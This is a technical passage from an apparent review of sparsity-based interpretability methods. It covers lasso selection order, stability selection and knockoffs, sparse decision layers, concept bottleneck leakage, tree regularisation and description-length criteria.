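Between λ = 1.2 and λ = 0.7, c is the only feature in the model. Its coefficient shrinks after a and b enter, but it reaches zero only when λ does. Wong and colleagues use the elastic net, which adds a squared term to the L1 penalty. Their formula for the highest useful penalty implies that the first feature to enter is still the one with the largest covariance with the target, so c would also enter first in the elastic net.

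The first feature selected is the one that best predicts y by itself, which here is c. The variance of y is 2, and the best prediction from c alone leaves an error of 0.56, while the best prediction from a alone leaves 1. Someone who can measure only one feature should therefore measure c. But if all three features are available, dropping c and refitting does not increase the error, while dropping a increases it by about 0.44. The Shapley values are about 0.67 for each feature, with c's higher by roughly 0.001.

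No single ranking gives the best set of features at every size. The best single feature is c, but the best pair is a and b, which together leave no error. A ranking that starts with c cannot have a and b as its first two entries.

### The irrepresentable condition

Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, worked out when the lasso can avoid features like c. Take an irrelevant feature and predict it from the relevant ones by least squares. Add up the coefficients of that prediction, first reversing the sign of any that belongs to a feature with a negative effect on y. The total must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature. In symbols, the irrepresentable condition is

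|C₂₁ C₁₁⁻¹ sign(β₁)| < 1 in every entry

where C₁₁ holds the covariances among the relevant features, C₂₁ holds the covariances of the irrelevant features with the relevant ones, and sign(β₁) lists the signs of the true effects. Apart from a technicality about totals that equal or approach 1, this condition is both necessary and sufficient for the lasso to find the true support, with the right signs, as the data grow.

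For c the total is 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2, so the condition fails. If y were b − a, the total would be 0.6 − 0.6 = 0 and c would stay out, although the correlations among the three features would be the same. The condition depends on the signs of the unknown effects, so a user generally can't check it from the inputs alone. Zhao and Yu simulated a similar case with 1,000 examples, in which the third feature was two thirds of each relevant feature plus some noise. The third feature entered first and never left when the effects were 2 and 3, but a suitable penalty kept it out when they were −2 and 3.

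The condition is guaranteed to hold if every correlation is below 1/(2q − 1), where q is the number of relevant features. For ten relevant features, that limit is about 0.05. Zhao and Yu also drew 1,000 random correlation matrices for each of several problem sizes, with all true effects positive. With 32 features, the condition held in 83% of the draws when 4 features were relevant and in 1.3% when 16 were. With 256 features, it held in about 20% of the draws when 32 were relevant and in none when 64 were. Real data may meet the condition more or less often than these matrices did, but it is clearly hard to meet when many features are relevant.

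Even when it holds, it promises only the right support. Consider

y = 2a + 1.5b + 1.5d

where b and d have a correlation of 0.6 and a is independent of both. All three features are relevant, so there is nothing for the condition to rule out. The covariance of a with y is 2, but b and d each have 1.5 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 2.4, because each gets credit for part of the other's effect. They enter at λ = 2.4, and a enters last, at λ = 2. Yet a has the largest coefficient, and dropping it and refitting costs 4, compared with 1.44 for b or d.

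### Independent features

These examples all rely on correlated features. *False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) tests whether the path is trustworthy when the features are independent. The test uses 1,010 observations of 1,000 independent, normally distributed features. Of these, 200 have a coefficient of 4 and the other 800 have a coefficient of 0, with added noise of variance 1. Because the 200 real effects are equal, a sensible ranking only has to put them ahead of the other 800.

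The lasso did not select all the real features before the false ones. Over 100 runs, an average of about 32 of the 200 real features (16%) entered before the first false one. In every run, the first false feature entered before 44% of the real ones had. At least 22 false features entered before the last real one, and in one run 54 did. Sorting the features by the size of their ordinary least-squares coefficients put all 200 real features on top with a probability of practically 1, so the data contained enough information to separate the two groups.

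The false features come from small chance correlations between independent features in a finite sample, here typically about 0.03. These correlations add up across the 200 real features that contribute to y, giving an irrelevant feature a covariance with y of typical size 1.8. The largest of 800 such values is likely to be about 5.9. The real features have covariances centred on 4 with the same spread, so only about 28 of the 200 exceed 5.9. This rough calculation uses covariances at the start of the path and ignores how the residual changes later, but its result is close to the 32 that Su and colleagues observed.

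Their main theorem shows that the problem is general. For any share of the real features that the lasso has found, there is a minimum share of false features among those it has selected, and this minimum rises as the lasso finds more real features. With a probability that approaches 1 as the problem grows, no point of interest on the path falls below the minimum by more than an arbitrarily small margin. This holds however large the effects are, even if y contains no noise, and however λ is chosen from the data. In some cases there is also a limit on the share of real features that the lasso can find. With 0.3 observations per feature and 15% of the features real, it never finds more than about 68% of the real ones.

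The theorem assumes independent normal features and linear sparsity, meaning that the real features remain a fixed fraction of all features, however small, as the problem grows. Older proofs that the lasso can recover the support perfectly let that fraction shrink towards zero, so the theorem does not contradict them. Which assumption suits a given dataset is debatable, but Su and colleagues also tried a case that looks very sparse, with 250 observations and 1,000 features, of which 18 were real. When the last real feature entered, 13.4% of the selected features were false on average. Without noise, the figure was 1.7%, and in 75% of the runs every real feature entered before any false one.

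### Shrinkage and greed

Su and colleagues attribute the selection of irrelevant features to shrinkage. When about half of the real features have been selected, the penalty λ is about as large as the effects themselves, so the selected features' coefficients are still far too small. The uncaptured part of their effect stays in the residual and acts like extra noise. Some of the many irrelevant features correlate with this noise by chance, strongly enough to be selected. Larger effects don't solve the problem because they also increase the noise. Zhao and Yu similarly explain that correlated irrelevant features are selected to compensate for the excessive shrinkage of the relevant ones.

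Su's later paper suggests that shrinkage is only part of the cause. It also covers forward stepwise regression, which has nearly the same problem even though it refits the selected features without shrinking them. At each step, forward stepwise adds the feature most correlated with the residual, which still contains the effects of all the real features that have not entered yet. Su therefore attributes the early errors to the greedy way these methods choose features.

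The paper derives the rank T of the first false feature. With n observations, p features and k equally strong real effects,

log T ≈ √(2n log p / k) − n/(2k) + log(n/(2p log p))

once k exceeds n/(2 log p). For 2,000 observations and 1,800 features, that threshold is about 133. Up to there, the real features all tend to enter before any false one. Beyond it, T falls as k grows. With 320 real features the formula puts the first false one at about rank 52, and simulations agreed closely. More real features thus lead to an earlier mistake, even though there are fewer irrelevant features to choose from.

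Correlations between features make the order of selection an even less reliable guide to importance. Su took the genotypes of 634 people with HIV at 463 locations and generated an artificial response from randomly chosen locations, so the locations with real effects were known. With 25 real effects, the first false location had an average rank of 15.4 on the lasso path. With 100, its average rank was 3.7, so on average fewer than three real locations came before it. Forward stepwise did somewhat better, with an average rank of 7.0.

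To catch such errors, Su proposes plotting each feature's rank on the path against its rank by least-squares t-value, which is the estimated coefficient divided by its standard error. A false feature that enters early tends to rank poorly by t-value. In the three-feature example, the plot would expose c because its least-squares coefficient is close to zero. However, ordinary least squares requires at least as many observations as features, and Su leaves open what should replace it when there are fewer.

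### Why an L0 penalty escapes

An L0 penalty causes no shrinkage, so the selected features keep their full least-squares coefficients. It also compares whole sets of features, whereas the lasso path and forward stepwise build up a set from correlations with a residual. Su and colleagues prove that some L0 penalty finds nearly all the real features and almost no false ones when the real effects are all equal and large enough, and there are more observations than real features. *Model Selection for High-Dimensional Regression under the Generalized Irrepresentability Condition* (2013) points out that, when features are correlated, the lasso needs the irrepresentable condition to succeed, but there is no fundamental reason why every method should need it.

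The three-feature example shows both the benefit and its limit. Using half the mean squared error plus λ for each feature, the costs are

- no features: 1
- only c: 0.28 + λ
- a and b: 2λ

The empty model has the lowest L0-penalized loss when λ is above 0.72, the model with only c when λ is between 0.28 and 0.72, and the model with a and b when λ is below 0.28. The L0 path therefore reaches the true support, which the lasso path never does, but c, the first feature selected, is dropped along the way. The sets along an L0 path need not be nested, so they may not define an order. Su and colleagues remark that the lasso is fast and the L0 method is accurate in this setting, and that a method with both properties would be highly desirable.

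A simpler response is to use the lasso only to shortlist variables. *Least angle and ℓ₁ penalized regression* (2008), a review, concludes that the lasso path contains the true model with high probability, along with some noise variables, and recommends passing the shortlist to a second step. Two well-known methods also limit the number of errors in the final selection.

### Stability selection

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, run the lasso on many random halves of the data, over a range of penalties, and count how often each feature enters. They keep the features whose frequency reaches a threshold π at some penalty in the range. If a run selects q of the p features on average over that range, the expected number of false selections is at most

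q² / ((2π − 1) × p)

With 1,000 features, q = 28 and π = 0.9, this comes to about 1.

The bound assumes that the lasso does no worse than random guessing and is equally likely to select any irrelevant feature. The second assumption fails for c, which the lasso is far more likely to select than an irrelevant feature unrelated to a and b. Subsampling alone would not remove c, because it enters first in nearly every half of the data and so has a selection frequency close to 1.

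Meinshausen and Bühlmann handle this with a randomised lasso, which varies the penalty from feature to feature. Suppose each run doubles each feature's penalty with probability ½. When only c gets the higher penalty, its covariance with the residual stays at 1.2λ after a and b have entered, below the 2λ now required for c to enter. Across the eight equally likely combinations of penalties, c enters in at most five, while a and b always enter once λ is low enough. A selection-frequency threshold of 0.9 therefore keeps a and b and drops c.

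They also tried the method on predicting vitamin production from the activity of 4,088 bacterial genes. They shuffled the values of all but six genes, so that only those six could carry real information. On the ordinary lasso path, three of the six stood out, and the other three could not be told apart from the shuffled genes. With the randomised lasso and subsampling, all six came ahead of every shuffled gene.

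How often a feature is selected measures how reproducible its selection is, not how large its effect is. For y = 5a + b, with plenty of data and a range of penalties that extends well below 1, a and b both enter every time, so their frequencies are equal although their ablation effects are 25 and 1. The guarantee does not concern effect sizes either. In *Variable selection with error control*, Shah and Samworth (2011) draw the halves in complementary pairs and prove a version that does not assume irrelevant features are alike. Their bound limits how many features are kept that the original method would rarely select. For instance, if the lasso selects 50 of 1,000 features, a threshold of 0.6 keeps, on average, at most a quarter of the selected features whose selection probability is below average. A false feature that the lasso selects consistently, like c, does not count as an error under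 this bound.

### Knockoffs

In *Controlling the false discovery rate via knockoffs*, Barber and Candès (2014) use the point of entry as evidence, but they compare it with a control. For every feature they construct a fake copy, called a knockoff, without looking at y. Each knockoff has the same correlations with the other features as its original. They then run the lasso on originals and knockoffs together. Feature j gets a score Wⱼ whose size is the penalty at which the feature or its knockoff first entered. The score is positive if the original entered first and negative if the knockoff did.

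The knockoff of c has the same correlation of 0.6 with a and with b as c does, so its covariance with y is also 1.2. Either c or its knockoff may enter first, so c's early entry no longer counts in its favour. The knockoff of a has a smaller covariance with y than a does, so a tends to enter before its knockoff.

For an irrelevant feature, positive and negative scores are equally likely. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many irrelevant features have strongly positive ones. To keep the expected share of false selections, known as the false discovery rate, at or below q, the method finds the smallest cutoff t for which

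(1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

and selects the features that score at least t. If 40 features score above t and 3 score below −t, the ratio is 4/40, which is just good enough for a rate of 10%.

Barber and Candès prove that this works for any number of relevant features, any effect sizes and any correlations short of exact redundancy. They assume a linear model with normal noise and more observations than features. *Panning for Gold* (2016) extends the method to high-dimensional problems and applies it to a genetic study of Crohn's disease, but the extension requires a model of how the features are distributed.

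The guarantee applies to the selected set as a whole. A false discovery rate of 10% means that, of 100 selected features, about 10 or fewer should be false on average, but these could be anywhere in the list, even at the top. The proof also works for many other scores, such as one based on forward selection, which can put the same real features in a different order. The order still affects how many real features the method finds. *Power of Knockoff* (2020) concludes that this number depends primarily on the ranking algorithm that supplies the scores, and that the best algorithm varies with the sparsity of the effects and the correlations between features. The user therefore has to choose the ranking algorithm, and a poor choice makes the method miss real features without breaking the guarantee.

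## Sparse decision layers on top of learned features

The methods for selecting inputs also work on the features inside a trained network. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, turns each photograph into 2,048 internal features. Its last layer, the decision layer, is linear and has one weight per feature for each class, or about two million weights for the 1,000 classes of photographs in ImageNet. Wong and colleagues refit only this layer, with a penalty that sets most of its weights to zero. On ImageNet, the refitted layer comes within two percentage points of the original accuracy with only 20 to 30 features per class.

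### The elastic net

For a numerical target, the elastic net minimises

½ × average of (y − θ₀ − θᵀx)² + λ × (α‖θ‖₁ + (1 − α) × ½‖θ‖₂²)

where x holds the features, each rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1, θ₀ is a constant and ‖θ‖₂² is the sum of the squared weights. With α = 1 this is the lasso. For classification, a loss suited to classes replaces the squared error.

The squared term matters when features are correlated. Suppose y = 3a + 2b, with a and b independent, and the network computes a twice, as two identical features. The data determine only the sum of the two copies' weights, which is 3, and the L1 penalty is the same whether one copy gets all the weight or both share it. The sum of squares is 9 if one copy has all the weight, but 4.5 if each has 1.5. The elastic net therefore splits the weight evenly, and both copies enter the model together.

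The even split makes the solution unique, but it can mislead anyone who sorts features by weight. With a weak penalty, b has a weight of about 2 and ranks above both copies of a, which have weights of about 1.5 each. Yet fixing both copies of a at their average value would raise the squared error by 9, while fixing b at its average would raise it by only 4.

In practice the squared term is small. Wong and colleagues set α to 0.99 in their timing tests, and later papers have copied that value. Identical features still get equal weights, but merely similar features can get quite different ones.

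The solver computes the regularisation path at 100 values of λ, which took about six hours for ImageNet on one graphics processor. Wong and colleagues then pick the sparsest layer on the path whose held-out accuracy is at most 5% below the best.

### The truncation test

To find out whether a short list of features accounts for a layer's decisions, Wong and colleagues kept only the largest weights for each class, ten for images and five for text, and measured accuracy again. They also measured the accuracy of the remaining weights alone. They did this for the original layer, which they call dense, and for the sparse one. All figures are percentages:

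| Task | Dense: all | Dense: top | Dense: rest | Sparse: all | Sparse: top | Sparse: rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 74.0 | 58.5 | 55.2 | 72.2 | 69.8 | 10.8 |
| ImageNet, adversarially trained | 61.2 | 29.0 | 34.7 | 60.0 | 45.8 | 19.8 |
| Ten types of place | 83.3 | 83.6 | 81.2 | 77.4 | 77.4 | 10.0 |
| Film review sentiment | 91.5 | 53.1 | 91.3 | 90.4 | 90.4 | 50.9 |
| Toxic comments | 83.3 | 55.4 | 57.9 | 82.5 | 82.3 | 50.0 |
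| Severely toxic comments | 71.5 | 50.0 | 50.1 | 67.6 | 50.0 | 50.0 |

On ImageNet, the sparse layer performs nearly as well with only the ten highest-weighted features for each class, and it performs badly without them. This is the closest a sparsity penalty comes to ranking features by importance.

Some of this follows from how many weights each class starts with. Cutting a class from about 20 weights to ten keeps half of them, while cutting it from 2,048 to ten keeps about one in 200. On the ten types of place, the sparse layer loses nothing when cut to ten weights per class, and the weights outside those ten perform exactly at chance, as expected if the layer already had at most ten features per class.

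The dense layer for places scores 83.6% with only its top ten features and 81.2% without them. Those features are sufficient but almost dispensable, so sufficiency alone is a poor measure of importance. In the sentiment model, removing the top five features lowers the dense layer's score by 0.2 points and the sparse layer's by about 39. Both layers use the same learned features, so the penalty created much of the sparse layer's reliance on a few of them rather than uncovering a ranking the dense layer already had.

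The test can also fail. For severely toxic comments, the top five features of the sparse layer do no better than chance, apparently because the truncated layer gives every comment the same label. The adversarially trained ImageNet model, whose training images were altered to cause errors, loses 14 points even with a sparse layer.

The test cuts each list at only one place, so any reordering of the top ten would get the same score. *AnyBottle* (2026), which selects small sets of internal features for classification, comes closer to what a hierarchy requires because it measures accuracy over a range of list lengths.

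### Can people predict the model?

Wong and colleagues also tested whether sparsity helps people anticipate a model's behaviour, a much weaker form of Lipton's simulation standard. They showed online workers five features that a layer uses for an unnamed class. Each feature appeared as a synthetic image that strongly activates it, along with its weight. The workers then chose which of three photographs best matched these images. A choice was correct if the model gave that photograph the highest probability for the class.

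Over about 1,000 tasks per layer, the workers were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the dense one, where guessing would give 33.3%. Knowing what objects look like may have helped them, but it cannot explain the whole difference, because they still scored 57.3% with the sparse layer and 30.6% with the dense one when the correct photograph did not belong to the class.

The five features were drawn at random from those whose weights were more than 5% of the largest weight. The sparse layer used about 39 features per class, so five features cover much more of its decision than of a dense layer's. The study therefore supports sparse layers as a source of short explanations, but it doesn't show that each feature is easier to understand. The instructions also presented the rescaled weights to workers as each pattern's "actual importance", an interpretation that the duplicated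 feature above makes doubtful.

### A debiased toxicity model

Wong and colleagues fitted sparse layers to two versions of the language model BERT that classify comments as toxic or not, and listed the words that most strongly activate each selected feature. Earlier work had found that the first version treated mentions of identity groups as evidence of toxicity, and developers had trained the second to remove this bias.

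In the first model, words for nationalities, religions and sexual identities made up 27% of the words listed for features that indicate toxicity. Debiasing apparently reversed this bias. In the debiased model, these words no longer stood out in the toxic features, and they made up 43% of the words for features that indicate a comment is *not* toxic.

Wong and colleagues confirmed this by adding "christianity" to the end of comments that the sparse model had correctly labelled toxic. This changed the label to non-toxic in 74.4% of cases. The model with the original decision layer labelled 62.2% of the same altered comments non-toxic. In the three examples they print, however, the score falls only slightly, from just above the 0.5 threshold to between 0.45 and 0.49.

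A sparse layer is a new classifier, so its weights don't describe the original network. Here it suggested a fault that the original also had, which was hard to see from the original's own weights. The 12-point difference between the two layers shows why the test must be repeated on the original.

Wong and colleagues used ablation to study individual errors. In the adversarially trained image model with a sparse layer, about 26% of the misclassifications could each be corrected by setting a single feature to zero. Workers shown a sample of these images judged that the responsible feature matched the image 71% of the time, compared with 17% for a random feature. Each ablation does measure importance, but only for one feature in one decision.

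### Sparse concept bottleneck models

In all these studies, people have to guess what an unnamed feature means. Concept bottleneck models, introduced in 2020, name their features. The network first predicts concepts such as "black wings", then predicts the class from those concepts alone. Many recent versions fit the last step with an elastic net, often using Wong and colleagues' solver.

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, count the concepts in use with the Number of Effective Concepts:

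NEC = number of non-zero weights in the last layer / number of classes

The recommended value is 5 features, few enough for a person to inspect easily. Models with about 30 are also common. In *Flexible Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025), standard sparse layers with about 30 features reached 57.0% accuracy on ImageNet with one underlying network and 73.0% with another, so accuracy depends heavily on the features as well as on how many the layer may use.

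A fixed budget of concepts per class can be too strict, because a class may need different concepts for different images, such as a peeled pineapple and one growing in a field. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, therefore count concepts per decision. For each image and class, they multiply every concept's score by its weight, sort the products by absolute value, and count how many it takes to reach 95% of the total. The average of these counts is the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC).

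Their own models obtain concepts from a sparse autoencoder trained on the network's features. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, names the concepts and labels about 1,000 images for each one. A new layer learns to predict these labels, and an elastic net connects the concepts to the classes. With an NCC of 5, the ImageNet model scored 72.2%, compared with 76.2% for the original network. On CUB, a set of photographs of 200 bird species, the figures were 73.7% and 76.7%. The ImageNet model uses few concepts for each decision but 2,572 altogether.

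Within one decision, these products do give a meaningful order. The concept scores have mean 0, so each product equals the change in the class's score if that concept's score were replaced with its average. But the final choice depends on the differences between the classes' scores. In De Santis and colleagues' model, "modem" and "radio" share concepts for antennas and for ports and switches. A shared concept can contribute a lot to both scores but hardly affect the choice between "modem" and "radio", which depends mainly on indicator lights and control knobs.

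### Concepts that carry other information

A named concept may also carry information that its name does not describe, a problem known as leakage. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) describes a model whose score for "young" also encodes the name of a basketball team, which helps the model predict "male". A reader would think the model was using youth as evidence for "male" when it was using the team name.

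Srivastava and colleagues prove that meaningless concepts can be enough. Let the network have d features and let each of k "concepts" be a random weighted sum of them. A dense linear layer on these concepts can imitate any linear classifier on the original features, with weights w, to within an expected squared error of

v × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖₂²

where v is the largest variance of the features in any direction. The error reaches zero at k = d, because the last layer can then undo the random mixing. So high accuracy does not show that the concepts mean anything.

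Sparsity makes this harder, since each class can combine only a few of the random sums. On ImageNet, random concepts scored 41.5% at an NEC of 5, compared with an average of 62.0% over six NEC levels from 5 to 30. On CUB, however, they scored 68.9% at an NEC of 5, better than the 53.5% of LF-CBM, an earlier method with real concept names.

Srivastava and colleagues also tested truncation on CUB by keeping only the five largest weights per class. This changed 0.12% of their own model's decisions, and between 49% and 98% of the decisions of three other models that had no limit on NEC. Their model's result was nearly guaranteed, because the model had only about five weights per class to begin with. The result shows that the five listed concepts account for the decision, but not what information those concepts carry.

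De Santis and colleagues found that Srivastava and colleagues' method leaked badly. When they replaced its concept names with random words, the model nearly matched the original network on CUB with only one or two concepts per decision. The cause was the labelling procedure, which looked for each concept only in images of the classes assigned to it, so learning a concept was almost the same as learning the class. When De Santis and colleagues labelled every concept on all images, accuracy fell with both real and random words. Their own model beat its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but the two were about equal at 10 and above. They conclude that limiting the number of concepts reduces leakage without eliminating it.

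Another way to look for leakage is to replace the predicted concepts with their true values, which should improve accuracy if the last layer uses each concept to mean what its name says. Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, did this for LF-CBM, which puts a sparse layer on continuous concept scores. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, LF-CBM's accuracy fell from 86.7% to 77.8% after 50 corrections, while the accuracy of a model that passes on only yes-or-no concepts rose from 86.8% to 89.3%. Leakage may not explain all of the fall, because the "true" values were themselves labels from an image-and-text model and had to replace scores on a different scale. Park reports that binary concepts prevent leakage, but *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) finds that they only reduce it.

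Leakage scores also need careful interpretation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) compares how much each predicted concept reveals about the class with how much the concept's true value does, and counts the excess as leakage. One of four designs scored almost zero, but only because it bypassed its concepts and predicted the class directly from the image. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proposes splitting the decision into a tree, with separate concepts at each branching point. With m branching points, a model would need about m times as many random concepts to preserve accuracy.

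Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues against removing leakage because real concept lists are usually incomplete, so a model without leakage must be inaccurate. He compared a bird classifier restricted to 22 concepts with one that also had 500 unnamed units and was penalised during training for errors it made when given the true concept values. The larger model scored 73.3%, compared with 47.6% for the restricted one, and still responded properly to corrections.

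For each bird species, the two models shared an average of 4.3 of the five features with the largest weights, about as many as two training runs of the restricted model did. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as evidence that the leaky model is no less interpretable. But it also shows a weakness of such lists, because the top five are almost the same in both models even though one gains 26 points of accuracy from unnamed units.

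### Features that remain opaque

A sparse layer shows how a model combines its features, but not how it computes them. *Not All Features Are Equal* (Lu and Yang, 2019) notes that the weights of a last layer are readable, but the features it receives mix simple and complex information. Wong and colleagues ran their prediction study on an adversarially trained network partly because synthetic images of an ordinary network's features are often hard to interpret.

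Naming the features only partly solves this. De Santis and colleagues acknowledge that predicting the concepts remains a black box and that no systematic method can tell whether a model has learned a concept as intended or through a coincidental pattern. The labels are also uncertain. In their comparison, GPT-4.1's labels for 293 bird attributes agreed with human labels on 69.5% of the images, and the human labels, each from a single non-expert, also contain many errors.

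## Penalties on how complex a network's computation is

A network that uses few features may still combine them in a way that nobody can follow. Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) point out in *Beyond Sparsity* that to work out a prediction, a person needs the procedure that turns the features into an output as well as the list of features. They therefore add a term to the training loss that penalizes the length of this procedure.

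### Tree regularisation

Their method, tree regularisation, measures the length with a decision tree, whose yes-or-no tests a person can follow by hand. Training works as follows:

1. Run the network on the training inputs and round each predicted probability to yes or no.
2. Fit a decision tree to these answers and prune the branches that do not improve the match.
3. Count the tests that each input goes through and take the average, Ω(W), where W is the network's list of weights.
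4. Train a small second network, the surrogate, to predict Ω(W) from W.
5. Adjust W to reduce the prediction loss plus λ times the surrogate's estimate, and repeat.

If three quarters of patients get an answer after one test and the rest after five, the average path length is two tests. Wu and colleagues prefer this average to the total number of tests in the tree, because the total would penalise a tree that needs few tests for most cases and many only for a few unusual ones.

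The surrogate is necessary because a small change in the weights either leaves the fitted tree unchanged or changes it abruptly, so Ω(W) gives no useful gradient for training, while the surrogate's estimate changes smoothly. Wu and colleagues train the surrogate on 50 to 100 examples of weights with their true path lengths. They take these from recent training steps and add random weights and weights from fresh training runs for variety. On speech data, a pass through the training set took 3,977 seconds with surrogate retraining, compared with 2,116 seconds for an ordinary L2 penalty, which penalizes squared weights. They retrain the surrogate only every 25 passes, so the average is 2,191 seconds.

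The first test of tree regularisation used points in a square with a curved boundary between two classes. Strong L1 and L2 penalties produced straight boundaries with poor accuracy. Tree regularisation produced step-shaped boundaries, which short decision trees can reproduce, and it classified better than L1 or L2 at average path lengths below five.

The main experiments used recurrent networks, which process a record one time step at a time. The sepsis data cover 11,786 intensive-care patients, with 35 measurements an hour, and the HIV data cover 53,236 patients, with 40 measurements every few months. A third task was to detect consonants such as "b" and "g" in recorded speech. Wu and colleagues trained networks with each type of penalty at many strengths and compared those whose trees had similar path lengths:

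| Task | Average path length | AUC gain over L1 and L2 | Tree agrees with network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis, five outcomes | 2–10 | 0.05–0.10 | 81–93% |
| HIV, low CD4 cell count | 10–15 | 0.03–0.15 | 84% |
| HIV, poor adherence to treatment | 19–25 | 0.03–0.05 | 90% |
| Speech | 20–30 | 0.05–0.10 | 85% |

Decision trees trained directly on the data were also less accurate at these lengths. The sepsis gains are the least certain, because the test set had only 294 patients. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) also describes these gains differently, as 0.05 to 0.15 at path lengths of 20 to 30.

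High accuracy could still require a long tree. To predict the need for mechanical ventilation with an AUC of 0.88, the network needed a tree with an average path of 60 tests. Wu and colleagues describe trees with an average path of up to 25 as small enough to follow by hand. Adding a hidden Markov model, which sorts the time steps into a few states, reduced the path length to 28, but the reader then has to understand that model as well.

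### Where the tree and the network disagree

A tree can explain the network's decision only where the two agree. When predicting death in hospital, they disagreed on 19% of test examples. Wu and colleagues argue that perfect agreement would be undesirable, because the network should be free to do something more complicated on difficult cases. But those are probably the cases where a doctor most wants an explanation. A hospital could run both models and flag the patients on whom they differ, but it would still have no explanation of the network's decisions for those patients.

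High agreement between the tree and the network can also be uninformative. If a network predicts death for 7% of patients, a tree with no tests that always predicts survival agrees with it 93% of the time. Even if a tree matched every output, the network might compute those outputs in a very different way. Tree regularisation therefore simplifies the function a network computes, but not necessarily how the network computes it.

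In some domains, no short tree fits all the inputs well. For these, Wu and colleagues propose a regional variant. Experts first divide the inputs into regions, such as patients with low, medium and high organ-failure scores. Each region r gets its own tree, its own surrogate and its own average path length Ωᵣ, and the penalty is

λ × (the largest Ωᵣ)

If two regions have path lengths of 2 and 8, only the second adds to the penalty. Wu and colleagues call their version an L0 penalty, although it is a maximum and not a count. Shortening either tree would reduce a penalty on the sum, and in a test with two regions, that penalty made the network give a single answer throughout one of them. In training, Wu and colleagues replace the maximum with sparsemax, a smooth function that puts weight on the most complex regions and exactly zero on the others.

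On an artificial problem with five regions and 250 training points, a network trained with the regional penalty reached 93% test accuracy with an average path length of 8.2. A single tree penalty for all regions gave 85% accuracy and a path length of 6.3, and an L2 penalty gave 86% and 16.1. On six real datasets, the regional trees still disagreed with their networks on 9% to 12% of examples.

### Networks that compile into rules

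There is nothing to disagree with if the network is itself a set of rules. DR-Net, which Qiao, Wang and Lin (2021), in *Learning Accurate and Interpretable Decision Rule Sets from Neural Networks*, designed for yes-or-no classification, has this property. It first turns every input into bits, such as "age is at most 50". Each hidden unit then computes

s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ − (sum of the positive weights) + 1

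and outputs 1 if s is exactly 1, and 0 otherwise. This happens only when every input with a positive weight is 1 and every input with a negative weight is 0, so the unit is a rule whose conditions are its non-zero weights. The output is 1 if at least one selected rule applies.

XOR takes two such rules. A unit with weight 1 on a and −1 on b has s = a − b, which is 1 only for "a and not b". Swapping the weights gives "b and not a".

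Both the conditions and the rules have trainable gates of the kind that Louizos and colleagues introduced. With m hidden units, the penalty is

(λ/m) × Σⱼ πⱼ(1 + Σᵢ πᵢⱼ)

where πⱼ is the probability that rule j is included, and πᵢⱼ is the probability that the rule contains condition i. Once all the gates are fully open or closed, the sum equals the number of rules plus the total number of conditions, which is 2 + 4 = 6 for XOR. Removing a rule also removes the cost of its conditions. The exact threshold at s = 1 has no useful gradient, so training substitutes an approximate one. It also alternates between improving the rules and choosing which of them to keep.

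DR-Net classified 84.4% of cases correctly on telescope data, 83.0% on census data and 69.7% on credit data, compared with 87.1%, 84.3% and 70.6% for an ordinary deep network. It was also more accurate than three other methods for learning rules, but its rule sets were not always short. On the census data, the total number of rules and conditions was 86, which works out to about six rules with an average of 13.5 conditions each. On the credit data, DR-Net's total was 13.8. A competing method reached 68.7% there with a total of 3.4, or roughly one rule with two conditions, and the difference in accuracy was well within the standard error.

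### Do shorter explanations help people?

Tree regularisation and DR-Net are both based on the assumption that people can use shorter procedures better. Wu and colleagues' evidence for this is informal, and comes from a sepsis specialist's comments on their trees. He found it sensible that the tree for ventilation relied on measures of breathing. He also noticed that the tree for death in hospital assigned a high risk to some young patients without organ failure. The network might share this fault, but agreement between tree and network was lowest for this outcome, so the odd rule might exist only in the tree. Wu and colleagues did not measure whether doctors did better with short trees than with long ones.

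Controlled experiments have had mixed results. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues showed online participants a linear model that predicted apartment prices. The model used either two features or eight, and its weights were visible or hidden. People who saw the weights of the two-feature model were best at predicting its output, but they did not follow its advice more closely. People who could see a model's weights were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, which the researchers suggest was due to information overload. The study of sparse decision layers described earlier tested only the easier of these tasks, predicting the model's output.

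In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), Lage, Chen and colleagues asked people to apply sets of rules, check a recommendation against them, or decide whether a changed input would alter the recommendation. Newly defined intermediate concepts affected people's performance more than repeated variables did. DR-Net's penalty would not reflect that difference, because it counts every condition equally.

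### Description length

Trees and rules suit tables of named measurements. A language model's internal activations don't come with names, so researchers often measure simplicity there by description length in bits. As the GPT-2 example showed, the sparsest code is not always the shortest. Ayonrinde and colleagues also use description length to decide when a sparse autoencoder should split a feature into narrower ones.

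Suppose that concepts A and B are each present half the time, independently of each other. An autoencoder can use one unit for each concept, or three units for "only A", "only B" and "both". The second code has fewer active units on average, 0.75 instead of 1, so a sparsity penalty favours it. But a unit that is on with probability p takes

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits to describe. The two-unit code therefore takes 2 bits and the three-unit code about 2.4, so description length favours leaving the concepts whole. If A and B instead occur together 45% of the time and each occurs alone 5% of the time, the three-unit code takes only about 1.6 bits, and splitting is worthwhile.

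They compared autoencoders that reconstructed images of handwritten digits with the same error. Those with the fewest active units learned features that looked like whole digits from the dataset, while those with many active units learned small fragments. Features resembling pen strokes, which can be reused in several digits, gave the shortest description. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that description length limits unwanted splitting and guides the choice of dictionary size. They add that how to ensure that the features affect the network's behaviour, which an importance measure would have to establish, remains an open question.

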